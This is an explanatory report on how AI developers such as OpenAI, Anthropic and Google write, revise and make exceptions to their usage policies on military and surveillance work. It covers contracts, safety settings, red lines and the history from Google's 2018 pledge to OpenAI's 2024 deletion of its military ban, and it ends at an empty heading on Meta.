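# How AI developers revise their acceptable use policies on military and surveillance work, and who decides

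## What an acceptable use policy is and how one can be changed

An acceptable use policy is a company's published rules on how customers may use its products. The large AI companies each publish one, some under the name "usage policy". Most of the rules deal with everyday abuse such as fraud, malware or harassment, but a few cover weapons, warfare and surveillance. Those few formally determine whether an army or an intelligence agency may use a model for its core work. Since 2024 several companies have loosened or reworded them, or made exceptions to them.

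A company can also set such a limit in three places outside the policy. It can state the limit in its AI principles, a public declaration of what it will and will not build. It can also write the limit into the contract with a particular customer, or build it into its safety stack, the technical controls it runs around the model.

| Where the limit sits | Whom it binds | Who can change it | What outsiders can see |
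|---|---|---|---|
| AI principles | The company, by its own word | The company alone | The whole text |
| Acceptable use policy | Customers and their users | The company alone, often after notice | The whole text, sometimes with older versions |
| Contract | The company and one customer | Both, by signing an amendment | Whatever one of them chooses to release |
| Safety stack | Anyone whose requests pass through it | The company, in some deals at the customer's request | Almost nothing |

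### Principles and public policies

A company's AI principles are a promise about its own conduct. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets out such principles in a five-page document, *Principles for National Security Partnerships*. In it, the company declines to support mass domestic surveillance, decisions on the use of force "without appropriate human judgment and accountability", and uses that evade the law or legal oversight. It does not rule out military operations, and it describes uses related to targeting as "not categorically disallowed". OpenAI promises to communicate later changes to the principles "directly" but does not specify to whom.

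An acceptable use policy applies to an AI developer's customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who submits inputs to Claude, the company's family of models, including people who reach Claude through a cloud provider, a reseller or another firm's app. A team at Anthropic monitors use and can warn, slow down or cut off a user who breaks the rules. The rules on weapons bar users from developing or operating software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid the development, procurement or use of weapons, and require OpenAI's approval for any national security, law enforcement or intelligence purpose.

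A company can rewrite such a policy without asking anyone. Anthropic promises to email customers when it does. Anthropic and OpenAI both published their latest revisions before they took effect. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced its revision on 8 October 2026, and the new rules applied from 12 November. OpenAI gave 30 days' notice from 21 October. Each company links to the previous version from its policy page, so readers can compare the two. OpenAI also keeps a dated list of changes going back to 2021, though most entries are a sentence or two long and describe the change in the company's own terms.

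The line between principles and policy is not always clear. In its October 2026 revision, OpenAI required national security customers to comply with the prohibitions in its *Principles*, which had previously bound only OpenAI. The usage policy links to the *Principles*, so OpenAI could in theory change what the policy forbids by editing that document.

### Contracts with governments

A public policy is legally binding on a customer because the customer's contract includes it. For ordinary customers this is automatic. Anthropic (2024), in its terms for people who use Claude through Google's cloud service Vertex, made the policy part of the contract and reserved the right to update it, so those customers must follow whichever version is currently public.

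A government agency can negotiate a government exception, which is a contract term that allows a use the public policy forbids. The term overrides the policy for that agency, but the policy still binds everyone else. Anthropic states in its policy that it may "tailor use restrictions" for certain government customers if it judges that the contract and safeguards adequately address the potential harm. OpenAI also reserves the right to grant "case-by-case exceptions" to specific partners.

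How much of a developer's public policy applies to a government agency depends on how the agency buys the model. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explained the differences in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). When an agency buys a model as ordinary commercial software, the starting point is the seller's standard terms, including its acceptable use policy, and the agency gets wider rights only if the seller agrees. An "other transaction" agreement, which the US military uses for research and prototypes, is outside the standard procurement regulations, and the two sides negotiate its terms. In 2025, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) used such agreements to award Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI up to $200 million each.

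Many agencies make commercial purchases through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing terms for the whole federal government. Under GSA's *Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023), a supplier may revise its terms alone after the award only if the revision is not material. Both sides must sign any revision that changes the government's rights or obligations. A supplier that believes an agency has broken the rules must keep providing the service while it pursues its claim.

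Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for agencies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft, a new version of the usage policy does not take effect during an agency's current order unless the agency buys more services in that time or the law requires the change. An agency can therefore work for months under a version that is no longer on the public page. The delay applies to both stricter and looser rules. These terms do not automatically apply to prototype agreements.

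A contract amendment is a signed change to an existing agreement, and the parties often do not publish it. OpenAI published part of one in March 2026, days after it announced a deal with the Pentagon, but The Intercept (2026) reported that the company had released "only snippets" of the contract. Without the rest of the agreement, an outsider cannot tell whether another clause undoes the change.

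Much of the military work happens on classified networks, which governments keep separate from the internet and open only to people with a security clearance. The Pentagon grades its networks by "impact level". Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that Impact Level 6 holds information up to the secret level, the middle of the three US classification levels that DW lists (confidential, secret and top secret). Impact Level 7 is for highly restricted data. According to The Jerusalem Post, the work on classified networks includes mission planning and weapons targeting. Requests and answers on these networks are secret, so no journalist or outside researcher can compare them with the rules. The company may not see much either. OpenAI accepts in its principles that its "visibility may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings.

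### The safety stack

Principles, policies and contracts are written texts that someone has to put into practice. The safety stack is the set of technical controls that apply when a model is used. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Classifiers are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block some of them. Monitoring records use so that staff can review it.

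These controls do not match the written rules exactly. Anthropic tells users that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation" of its policy, and it lets vetted users in fields such as cybersecurity apply for adjusted safeguards. In military contracts, control over the safety stack is itself negotiable. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack. Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), citing The Information.

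Tillipman asks whether the government has a right to demand that OpenAI remove a classifier that blocks a lawful use, if the contract allows every lawful use. If it does, OpenAI's "full discretion" means rather little, but the published parts of the contract do not answer the question.

### Red lines and their disputed scope

A red line is a use that a company says it will not permit under any contract. Two red lines recur in the disputes between AI companies and the Pentagon, and it is easier to agree on a short name for each than on what it covers.

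Mass domestic surveillance means monitoring a country's own residents in bulk. OpenAI's principles apply the term to a government's "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring of its own population or of other people within its jurisdiction. A bulk programme with a legal basis and some constraints might fall outside that definition. The company's Pentagon contract instead bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In American intelligence law, "U.S. persons" mainly means citizens and permanent residents, so the principles cover a foreign student in Ohio but the contract probably does not. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, adds that the released text does not define "domestic surveillance", and that "intentionally" may exempt information about Americans that a model turns up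 during a broader task.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. OpenAI says appropriate human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must instead make informed decisions beforehand about matters such as the type of target, the area and the duration. A weapon could therefore meet the ordinary definition of autonomy and still pass OpenAI's test. Google's contract, in reported wording relayed by CGTN (2026), covers autonomous weapons "(including target selection)" only where "appropriate human oversight and control" is missing. Under both texts, much depends on who judges what is appropriate.

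### Six ways to loosen a limit

In a hypothetical case, a military analyst has several hundred possible targets, drawn from drone footage and intercepted messages, and wants a model to rank them by importance. An officer will read the list and decide what to strike. The analyst cannot get the ranking because the model developer's public policy bans "military and warfare" uses, the agency's contract incorporates the policy, and the developer has trained the model to refuse such requests. The developer could change that in six ways, but only two of them, deleting the ban and rewording it, would alter the public policy page.

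The simplest change is to delete the ban. If no other rule on the page covers targeting, the ranking then becomes a permitted use for this analyst and every other customer. Readers who didn't keep the old page may never notice, because nothing marks where the sentence was. When OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" in January 2024, it described the revision in its list of changes as an effort "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". Even people who watch for such changes can miss them. Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, summarised that revision for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms, but did not mention the deleted ban.

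The company could instead make the ban vaguer, for example by changing it to "You may not use our models to harm people with weapons". The analyst would argue that a ranked list is not a weapon and that the officer makes the decision, and the company might or might not accept this. A reader can see that the policy has changed but cannot tell from the new wording whether the model may now rank targets.

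A government exception leaves the public ban in place and adds a term to the agency's contract that allows the model to "analyse and prioritise military objectives". The public page can show, at most, that exceptions are possible. Anthropic has stated this since at least its *Usage Policy* (2024), which does not list the agencies that have exceptions or the uses they cover. A company can choose to disclose more. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* disclosed exceptions for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis" and added that the company's other restrictions, including the one on the design or use of weapons, remained. Under an exception with that scope, an analyst could probably ask the model for warning of an enemy's movements, but asking it to rank the same units for attack would be much harder to defend.

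An all-lawful-purposes clause goes further than an exception, which permits one use and leaves the rest of the ban in place. The clause lets the government use the model for anything the law allows, as OpenAI, Google and others agreed in 2026. Armies may lawfully choose targets in war, so the analyst can go ahead without asking the company. If a use is legally doubtful, the government is, in Tillipman's words, "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". The public page may still show the ban on "military and warfare" unchanged, so a reader would need an announcement, a leak or the contract itself to learn that it no longer applies to this customer.

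A company can change what its policy allows by reinterpreting it, without changing the text. For example, someone at the company might decide that "military and warfare" means operating weapons, and that a ranked list is desk analysis. Real policies leave room for this. Anthropic's rule about tracking people and their property bars "battlefield management" without defining it, and it is unclear whether that would cover a list of enemy radar sites. OpenAI expects past decisions to give its principles meaning, like "case law", and plans to share that precedent "with the company", but does not promise to publish it.

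Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer has reinterpreted its policy or made an exception to it. In March 2026 Tillipman, citing the Washington Post, wrote that Claude was generating proposed targets in the US campaign in Iran, through a system made by the defence contractor Palantir. Anthropic's public policy did not show whether this use was allowed by a contract term, a generous reading of the rules, or neither.

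Finally, the company can change the model's technical safeguards without changing any document. It can switch off a classifier on the agency's network or supply a version of the model with less refusal training, so that a request that used to fail now returns a ranked list. If the contract still bans the use, it remains forbidden, but nothing prevents it. If the contract already allows all lawful purposes, the model's refusal was the last obstacle, which is why Google's reported promise to adjust its settings matters as much as the wording on weapons. OpenAI claimed in February 2026 that other AI labs, which it did not name, had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. Readers of the public policy page cannot check such a claim. The analyst would notice the difference, but works on a classified network and cannot tell anyone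 outside it.

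## 2018 to 2023: Google's pledge after Project Maven and OpenAI's ban on military use

Google published its limits on military AI in June 2018, after a dispute with its staff over a Pentagon contract for Project Maven, a programme that used AI to analyse drone video. An army can use what such software finds in the footage to decide where to strike, though the software itself doesn't fire weapons.

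Thousands of Google employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, to cancel the Project Maven partnership, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Dozens resigned the following month. *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* (Digital Trends) put the number of signatures at more than 4,000.

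About a week before it published its AI principles, Google announced that it would not renew the Project Maven contract, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). It did not cancel the contract, so the existing work could continue until the contract expired. It was unclear whether Google would accept another contract like it, and Pichai at least partly answered that question when he published the principles on 7 June.

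### What Google ruled out and what it left open

Pichai described the principles as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Seven of them are aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. After these comes a section headed "AI applications we will not pursue", in which Google promised not to design or deploy AI in four areas:

- technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm"
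- weapons, and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury
- surveillance technology that breaches "internationally accepted norms"
- anything with a purpose that conflicts with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights"

The entry on overall harm allows Google to proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believes the benefits are substantially greater. The entry on international law places few additional limits on work for an army that follows the laws of war, since those laws permit a great deal of killing. Most of the pledge's limits therefore come from the entries on weapons and surveillance.

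A missile guidance system is plainly a weapon technology, but a program that counts vehicles in drone footage is harder to classify. Its principal purpose is arguably to count vehicles, which is useful for a flood rescue as well as an air strike. If an analyst checks the count and an officer then chooses a target, the program arguably facilitates the injury only indirectly. However, the words "or implementation" in the pledge seem to cover a harmless tool built into a harmful system. Pichai's post did not mention Maven, so readers could not tell whether the new rules would have stopped the contract that led to them.

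Google also said it would consider how closely it was involved in a use, from supplying general-purpose tools to integrating them for a customer or building something custom. This presumably made it easier to sell a defence ministry a ready-made image recognition service than to build it a targeting system, though Google did not say how much the distinction mattered. The Intercept noted in *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) that Google sold AI services to the Israeli Ministry of Defense while the principles were in force, and took this as evidence that such principles are mostly public relations. The principles might equally have allowed the sale, and outsiders had no way to find out.

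The surveillance entry depends on "internationally accepted norms", but Google named no treaty or other standard that contained them. Four years later, its reviewers were still working out what the phrase meant. Google acknowledged in its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* that countries often disagree about what counts as surveillance, and that "norms" can mean different things across cultures, regions and periods. With help from Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy on business and human rights, the company settled on four minimum requirements: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality.

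Google was also piloting a procedure for applying them. Reviewers first considered the end use, including whether the surveillance was targeted, mass or indiscriminate. They then considered who the user was, and finally possible safeguards, such as a contract term requiring the customer to blur faces. Google said some government surveillance might be more acceptable in an emergency, and gave contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. The outline did not exclude all mass surveillance, although a bulk programme would have trouble passing a serious test of necessity and proportionality. The wording of the 2018 pledge stayed the same, but its practical meaning now depended on internal guidelines that Google could revise separately.

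The principles also expressly allowed Google to continue working with governments and armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Google promised to "actively look for more ways to augment the critical work of these organizations". Neither the examples nor the four exclusions named intelligence analysis, the kind of work that had caused the protest.

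Readers have disagreed about how firm the pledge was. Kelleher's 2018 headline called it vague. After Google replaced the pledge's language on human rights, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called the old wording a "clear and bold commitment" in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025). Both descriptions are partly fair, because the pledge was weak in borderline cases but publicly committed Google to refusing some business. Employees or journalists could quote it back at the company.

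### The people who applied the principles

Six months after publishing the principles, Google described the process it had set up to review new projects, products and business deals. There were three groups:

- A "responsible innovation team" made the initial assessments. It included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, policy and privacy advisers and lawyers, some of them part-time.
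- Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on technology and its applications.
- A council of senior executives took the hardest cases and those that affected several products.

9to5Google pointed out that the company did not name the leaders or members of any of these groups.

Google's reviewers had the power to decide whether the company should pursue an application, according to *The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page company summary. Executives decided if more than one product might be affected. A decision could become a precedent for later cases. In the first six months, Google completed more than 100 reviews. Most projects passed, some had to change, and Google held back a few, including a general-purpose facial recognition service for developers. WIRED's report *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* confirms that the responsible innovation team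 sometimes blocked ideas that it thought would breach the principles.

It is much less clear how the review process worked for military contracts. The process covered deals as well as products, so reviewers could in theory have considered a Pentagon contract. But none of the cases Google described in its six-month update involved a military customer, and Google did not publish the decisions themselves.

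The groups applied the principles but had no stated role in changing them. Jen Gennai, a member of the responsible innovation team, had helped write the original text, but Google did not promise that the team would see proposed changes in advance or be able to object to them. The executives on the council may well have had influence over changes because of their jobs, but Google did not describe this as one of the council's functions. Google had kept the principles "intentionally high-level to allow flexibility as technology and circumstances evolve", which gave the reviewers wide latitude to interpret the text without amending it.

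In 2022 Google moved the responsible innovation team into its company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity, which it said would let it govern all its products more centrally. The team still consisted of Google employees reviewing Google's plans.

### The outside council that lasted nine days

Google had planned from the start to add outsiders. On 26 March 2019 Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Kent Walker was Google's head of global affairs. The council had eight members:

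| Member | Background |
|---|---|
| Alessandro Acquisti | Behavioural economist and privacy researcher, Carnegie Mellon University |
| Bubacarr Bah | Mathematician, African Institute for Mathematical Sciences |
| Joanna Bryson | AI ethics researcher, University of Bath |
| William Burns | Former US deputy secretary of state |
| De Kai | Machine translation researcher, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology |
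| Luciano Floridi | Philosopher of information, University of Oxford |
| Dyan Gibbens | Head of Trumbull, a drone company |
| Kay Coles James | President of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank |

At least two of them had worked in defence or foreign policy. Burns had been a diplomat for 33 years. Gibbens had worked on the engineering and logistics of the Global Hawk drone, according to the longer biographies that Google (2019) released.

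The council would have been purely advisory. It could not stop a project, had no vote on the principles and had no right to see changes to them before publication. Google planned four meetings during 2019 and a published report summarising the discussions. Piper (2019), in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, listed military applications of AI among the subjects the council was meant to consider, so it might have discussed where the 2018 pledge should apply. Google also left the agenda open, telling Reuters that it wanted to "see what agenda they want to set" (Dave, 2019).

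The council collapsed because of disputes over its membership. Acquisti announced his resignation on 30 March, and on 1 April thousands of employees circulated a petition to remove James over her comments about transgender people and immigration, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*. The choice of Gibbens also revived worries about military work, according to Inquirer's *Google Breaks up Artificial Intelligence Ethics Board* (2019), which cited Vox. On 4 April Google said in a note added to Walker's announcement that the council could not function as intended and that the company was "going back to the drawing board".

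Google promised to find other ways to get outside opinions. It later consulted outsiders, including Business for Social Responsibility, but Google chose the questions. According to Google's summary of its review process, reviewers consult "trusted external advisors" if they think it necessary.

### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among the examples. A separate entry banned "high risk government decision-making" in areas such as law enforcement and migration. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reproduces the wording in an appendix.

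OpenAI's ban was much blunter than Google's pledge, with no test of principal purpose and no list of acceptable military work. The Intercept called it "a remarkably strong, clear document" by the standards of the industry. But it was ambiguous in one respect, because it listed "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm. The natural reading is that OpenAI considered all military use dangerous and banned all of it. However, a customer who wanted to sort an army's invoices could have argued that the ban didn't apply because the work posed no risk of physical harm.

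It is unclear exactly when OpenAI added "Military and warfare" to its policy's disallowed uses. According to its list of changes, the company merged its rules on use cases and content into one policy on 15 February 2023 and gave "more specific guidance" on disallowed activity in high-risk industries. A surviving copy of the page from that date contains the heading about physical harm but not the examples under it, so it doesn't show whether military use was among them. The Intercept quoted the words from the live page on 8 May 2023. OpenAI lists no revision between February 2023 and January 2024, so if the list is complete, the ban was already in the February version. It could be older, because OpenAI had kept lists of disallowed uses since at least 2021.

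The Intercept's article was also an early test of whether OpenAI would stand by the ban. At a conference in March 2023, someone had asked Phillip Chudoba, a senior official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, how his office might use AI. The agency analyses satellite images and maps for the US military and intelligence services and helps them locate targets. Chudoba replied, "We're all looking at ChatGPT", and described a future system that would predict things a human analyst might miss.

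The Intercept asked OpenAI whether its policy ruled this out. Sam Altman, the chief executive, referred the reporter to a spokesperson, Alex Beck, who would not comment on Chudoba's remarks. When the reporter asked how OpenAI would enforce the policy in this case, Beck sent a link to the policy and declined to say more.

Chudoba was describing an expectation, and the article contains no evidence that his agency was already using ChatGPT for such work, so OpenAI's silence doesn't show that it was tolerating a breach. But if the ban meant what it appeared to mean, OpenAI could easily have said that such work would be prohibited, and saying so would have committed it to very little. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that the episode showed "the weakness of leaving it to companies to police themselves".

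The policy's wording left enforcement to OpenAI's discretion. It said that OpenAI "may ask" a customer who broke the rules to make changes, and that repeated or serious violations "may result in further action", including suspension. In January 2024, days after OpenAI removed the ban, The Intercept reported signs that US military personnel were using customised versions of ChatGPT to speed up paperwork (*OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*).

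### No rule for changing either text

Neither company had said who would have to approve a change to its limits, whether it would give reasons, or whether it would tell anyone outside the company beforehand. In 2018, Google announced "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". A later version of its *AI Principles* added, directly below the four exclusions, that "this list may evolve". OpenAI wrote that its policies "may change as we learn more about use and abuse of our models". None of these statements set limits on how the policies could change. When Google dropped its exclusions in February 2025, as EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recorded, it had no published procedure for doing so.

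OpenAI's rules on notice of policy changes protected its customers. The terms of use that OpenAI (2023) issued in March incorporated the usage policies. If a change materially harmed a user's rights or obligations, OpenAI had to notify the user at least 30 days before it took effect. All other changes applied immediately. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), from August, promised business customers 30 days' notice of changes with a material impact, but let OpenAI decide in its "sole judgment" which changes qualified. Lifting a ban gives customers more freedom, so under the March terms OpenAI could delete the words "military and warfare" with immediate effect. People against whom a military might use OpenAI's products were not parties to either contract, and OpenAI owed them no notice.

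## 2024: OpenAI deletes its ban, and Anthropic and Meta write exceptions for governments

OpenAI rewrote its usage policy on 10 January 2024 and dropped its ban on "military and warfare". The table compares the two versions, using wording The Intercept quoted and screenshots from The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems*.

| | Before 10 January 2024 | From 10 January 2024 |
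|---|---|---|
| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Don't "use our service to harm yourself or others" |
| Weapons | Bans "weapons development" | Bans users from acting to "develop or use weapons" |
| Military use | Bans "military and warfare" | No mention |

The new text also barred users from injuring others, destroying property or breaking into computer systems. It was stricter than the old text in one respect, because the old entry on weapons covered only their development, not their use. But the old ban on military use had presumably covered most uses of weapons.

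### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI did not announce that it had removed the ban. The Intercept reported the removal two days later, after asking the company for an explanation. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, replied that OpenAI wanted "universal principles that are both easy to remember and apply", since ordinary users could now build their own customised chatbots with its tools. OpenAI described the new page as clearer and more readable. Those aims may explain why the company shortened a long list of rules, but they don't explain why it removed a three-word ban that was already easy to remember.

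Felix explained the change more fully in a later email, which The Intercept apparently added to its article on 16 January. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He said OpenAI meant the new policy to provide clarity "and the ability to have these discussions".

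On the same day, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, discussed the work in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024), the company was collaborating on DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, announced in 2023, and had held early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans. Makanju described the old rule as "essentially a blanket" prohibition, Tangermann reported in Futurism. So OpenAI had read the ban broadly, although the wording allowed a narrower reading.

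The Washington Times (2024) gave a more specific motive, reporting that OpenAI had changed its rules so that its work with the Defense Department could go ahead, amid confusion about whether the projects broke the old ones. If that is right, OpenAI adjusted its policy to fit existing projects.

These explanations can all be true, since a company may well tidy up a page and remove an obstacle to a contract in the same edit. But OpenAI mentioned only the tidying until a journalist published the story, and its list of changes still mentions nothing else.

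The deletion was also much broader than OpenAI's stated purpose required. It removed the ban for every customer and every kind of military work, subject only to the rules on harm. OpenAI could have kept the ban and added an exception for defensive cybersecurity and veterans' healthcare, two of the areas Google had listed as acceptable military work in 2018.

### From a ban on military use to a judgement about harm

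A reader could apply the old policy knowing only whether a project was military. Applying the new one requires knowing what the software does, how it contributes to an injury and how direct a contribution has to be before it counts as harm. Outsiders seldom have that information about military projects, so in practice OpenAI makes the judgement alone.

Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the old text had clearly disallowed military work, while the new one "emphasizes flexibility and compliance with the law". She argued that legal compliance is a weak limit because developing weapons and fighting wars are often lawful. She also warned that language models' errors and biases could increase civilian casualties. Khlaaf had co-written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risks of military use.

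Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, said the change from "military and warfare" to "weapons" would let OpenAI support a military's operational systems as long as the work did not involve developing weapons in a narrow sense. She thought it would be "disingenuous" to treat a weapon as separate from the command systems that direct it. A program that schedules refuelling aircraft for bombers, for example, is not a weapon and injures nobody by itself, but the bombing depends on it.

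OpenAI replied that the important prohibitions had survived. Felix said that the bans on developing or using weapons, injuring people and destroying property also applied to the military. Makanju repeated at Davos that the company would keep its ban on developing weapons, according to Semafor's *OpenAI is working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity projects*. Taken literally, Felix's answer is strict, since injuring people and destroying property are a large part of warfare. However, he declined to say whether the rule on harm covered all military use and did not explain how it applied to indirect help.

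There is a reasonable case for the new approach, since a rule about harm can distinguish a suicide prevention service for soldiers from a targeting system, while a blanket ban prohibits both. The critics' objection is strongest against the way OpenAI introduced the rule, because the company published no examples of permitted military work and did not say who would decide what was permitted.

### OpenAI's later rules: internal review, then approval

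OpenAI described a procedure nine months later. On 17 October 2024, *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) reported on the company's search for military customers. A week later, OpenAI (2024) published a statement on its approach to AI and national security, on the same day the White House issued a memorandum on the same subject.

OpenAI said it had spent several months developing a framework for assessing national security partnerships. Its Product Policy and National Security teams led a "formal process" that checked each proposed use against the usage policy and four values: democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. OpenAI explained these values in very general terms, such as "AI should be used for the common good", which supporters of almost any defence project would probably say their project does.

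OpenAI gave mild examples. It was already working with DARPA on network defence and with the US Agency for International Development on paperwork, and it suggested scientific research, logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm as future work. It restated its policy as a ban on using its technology "to harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons".

Six weeks later OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril that was harder to reconcile with that sentence. Anduril makes military hardware and software, including systems that defend against drones. In a press release carried by ASDNews, *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the companies proposed to improve how US and allied forces "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time". OpenAI's models would help combine urgent data, reduce the load on human operators and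 improve their understanding of the situation. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) noted that counter-drone work was only the "initial focus".

A drone is property, and soldiers often respond to a hostile one by destroying it. The press release also listed "legacy manned platforms", meaning aircraft with people aboard, among the aerial threats. It did not explain how the work complied with OpenAI's usage policy. OpenAI might have reasoned that a model that only summarises sensor data does not use a weapon, or that self-defence is not the kind of harm the policy covers, or it might have granted an exception. The release promised "robust oversight" without naming an overseer. Altman justified the partnership by saying it would protect American military personnel. The arrangement resembled the situation Suchman had described in January, in which a company supports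 a weapon system without building the weapon.

OpenAI made its next important change in its October 2025 rewrite, when it added "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval" to its list of prohibited uses. A printout of OpenAI's page from 3 October contains the line, and the rules took effect on 29 October, so customers had at least 26 days to read them. In its list of changes, OpenAI describes the rewrite as a move to "a universal set of policies" across its products and does not mention the new requirement.

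Since the end of October 2025, OpenAI's public policy has therefore required the company's approval for national security use. The October 2024 statement had described an internal review, but OpenAI could have ended or weakened that practice without editing its rules. The new clause also obliges customers to seek approval, so an intelligence agency that opens ordinary accounts and starts work without asking is breaking the policy, even if the work is harmless.

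The version in force since 20 November 2026 extends the requirement to law enforcement and describes approval in more detail. OpenAI considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply, and an approval covers only the partner, use and conditions that the company has accepted. The list of changes mentions the approval requirements, which makes it a much better guide than the entry for January 2024.

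Several things are still missing from the text:

- who inside OpenAI gives the approval
- whether anyone outside the company reviews it
- whether OpenAI will publish the approvals it gives, or even count them
- which of the policy's bans an approval can lift

The last gap matters most for weapons, because the policy allows exceptions to "certain restrictions" without specifying which. OpenAI's national security principles still apply to every customer, but they do not rule out weapons as such. OpenAI says in the principles that systems that automate large parts of targeting need "heightened scrutiny", and that reviewers should consider how close a system is to the use of force and whether people can manage it effectively. It also rejects a firm line between offence and defence, although the Anduril project's defensive purpose had been its main selling point in December 2024.

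The public ban on weapons is probably a default that OpenAI can lift for a government after a review. It is unclear how narrowly the company defines each use it approves. A single agreement, such as the one it reached with the Pentagon in February 2026, might count as approval for many uses.

### Anthropic's exceptions for intelligence agencies

Anthropic also wanted government customers in 2024, but its public rules were a serious obstacle. The usage policy that took effect on 6 June banned users from tracking a person's location or communications without consent, and gave "battlefield management applications" as an example. It also banned obtaining private information without permission, and any official law enforcement use except for office work, such as accounting, and some analysis to find missing people. An intelligence agency could hardly have worked under these rules, because it monitors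 people without their consent.

Anthropic left the bans in place and used contracts to exempt particular agencies. It disclosed the arrangement in the same month, when it made two models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, available to US intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic gave three examples of the foreign intelligence analysis that the exceptions permitted:

- combating human trafficking
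- identifying covert campaigns of influence or sabotage
- giving warning of possible military activity, so that diplomats have time to prevent it

Anthropic said that all its other restrictions remained, including those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions applied "at present" only to models at "AI Safety Level 2", a grade in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the safeguards a model needs to how dangerous it could be. Extending the exceptions to a model with a higher grade would need a new decision, which Anthropic did not promise to announce.

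Anthropic's disclosure was more specific than anything OpenAI had published about its military work by then, but it described the permitted purpose without listing the clauses Anthropic had set aside. Foreign intelligence analysis must involve some tracking of people without their consent, so the exceptions presumably lifted the ban on such tracking at least in part. It is unclear whether they also affected the ban on battlefield management, which the policy does not define. That ban appears in the same entry of the policy, and Anthropic did not name it among the restrictions that remained.

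Anthropic's announcement also differed from its public policy on weapons. The announcement described a restriction on "the design or use of weapons", while the policy's entry on weapons banned users from producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing them but did not mention using them. Anthropic may have been referring to a separate rule against facilitating acts of violence, which would cover most uses of a weapon against people.

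### "In Anthropic's judgment"

The usage policy allows such exceptions only if the contract's restrictions and the available safeguards are, "in Anthropic's judgment", adequate to mitigate the harms that the policy addresses.

The phrase about judgement means that the policy requires only that Anthropic consider the safeguards adequate. Even if a critic showed that they were inadequate, Anthropic could still have kept to its policy.

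Anthropic's standard for exceptions covers all the harms that the usage policy addresses, so the company cannot properly approve one by considering only, say, the risk of a data leak. But the standard calls only for mitigating those harms, which means reducing them, and it does not specify by how much.

The rule also doesn't list any restriction that Anthropic can never relax. The assurance about weapons was in the announcement, which described the exceptions of June 2024 and placed no condition on later contracts. Anthropic could therefore agree to weapons work with another agency without changing its public policy. The rule refers only to "certain governmental customers" and doesn't require the government to be American, allied or democratic. The phrase "elected governments" appears in Anthropic's announcement but not in the rule.

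Some discretion is hard to avoid, because a public rulebook cannot set suitable conditions for every secret programme. A company that judges each case can also refuse one. Readers of the sentence at least learn that government customers may have different rules, which gives journalists and legislators a reason to ask about them. However, Anthropic did not commit to recording its reasons, involving outsiders or disclosing new exceptions. It promised to evaluate its partnerships and their effects regularly, but not to publish the results.

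### Meta's exception for Llama

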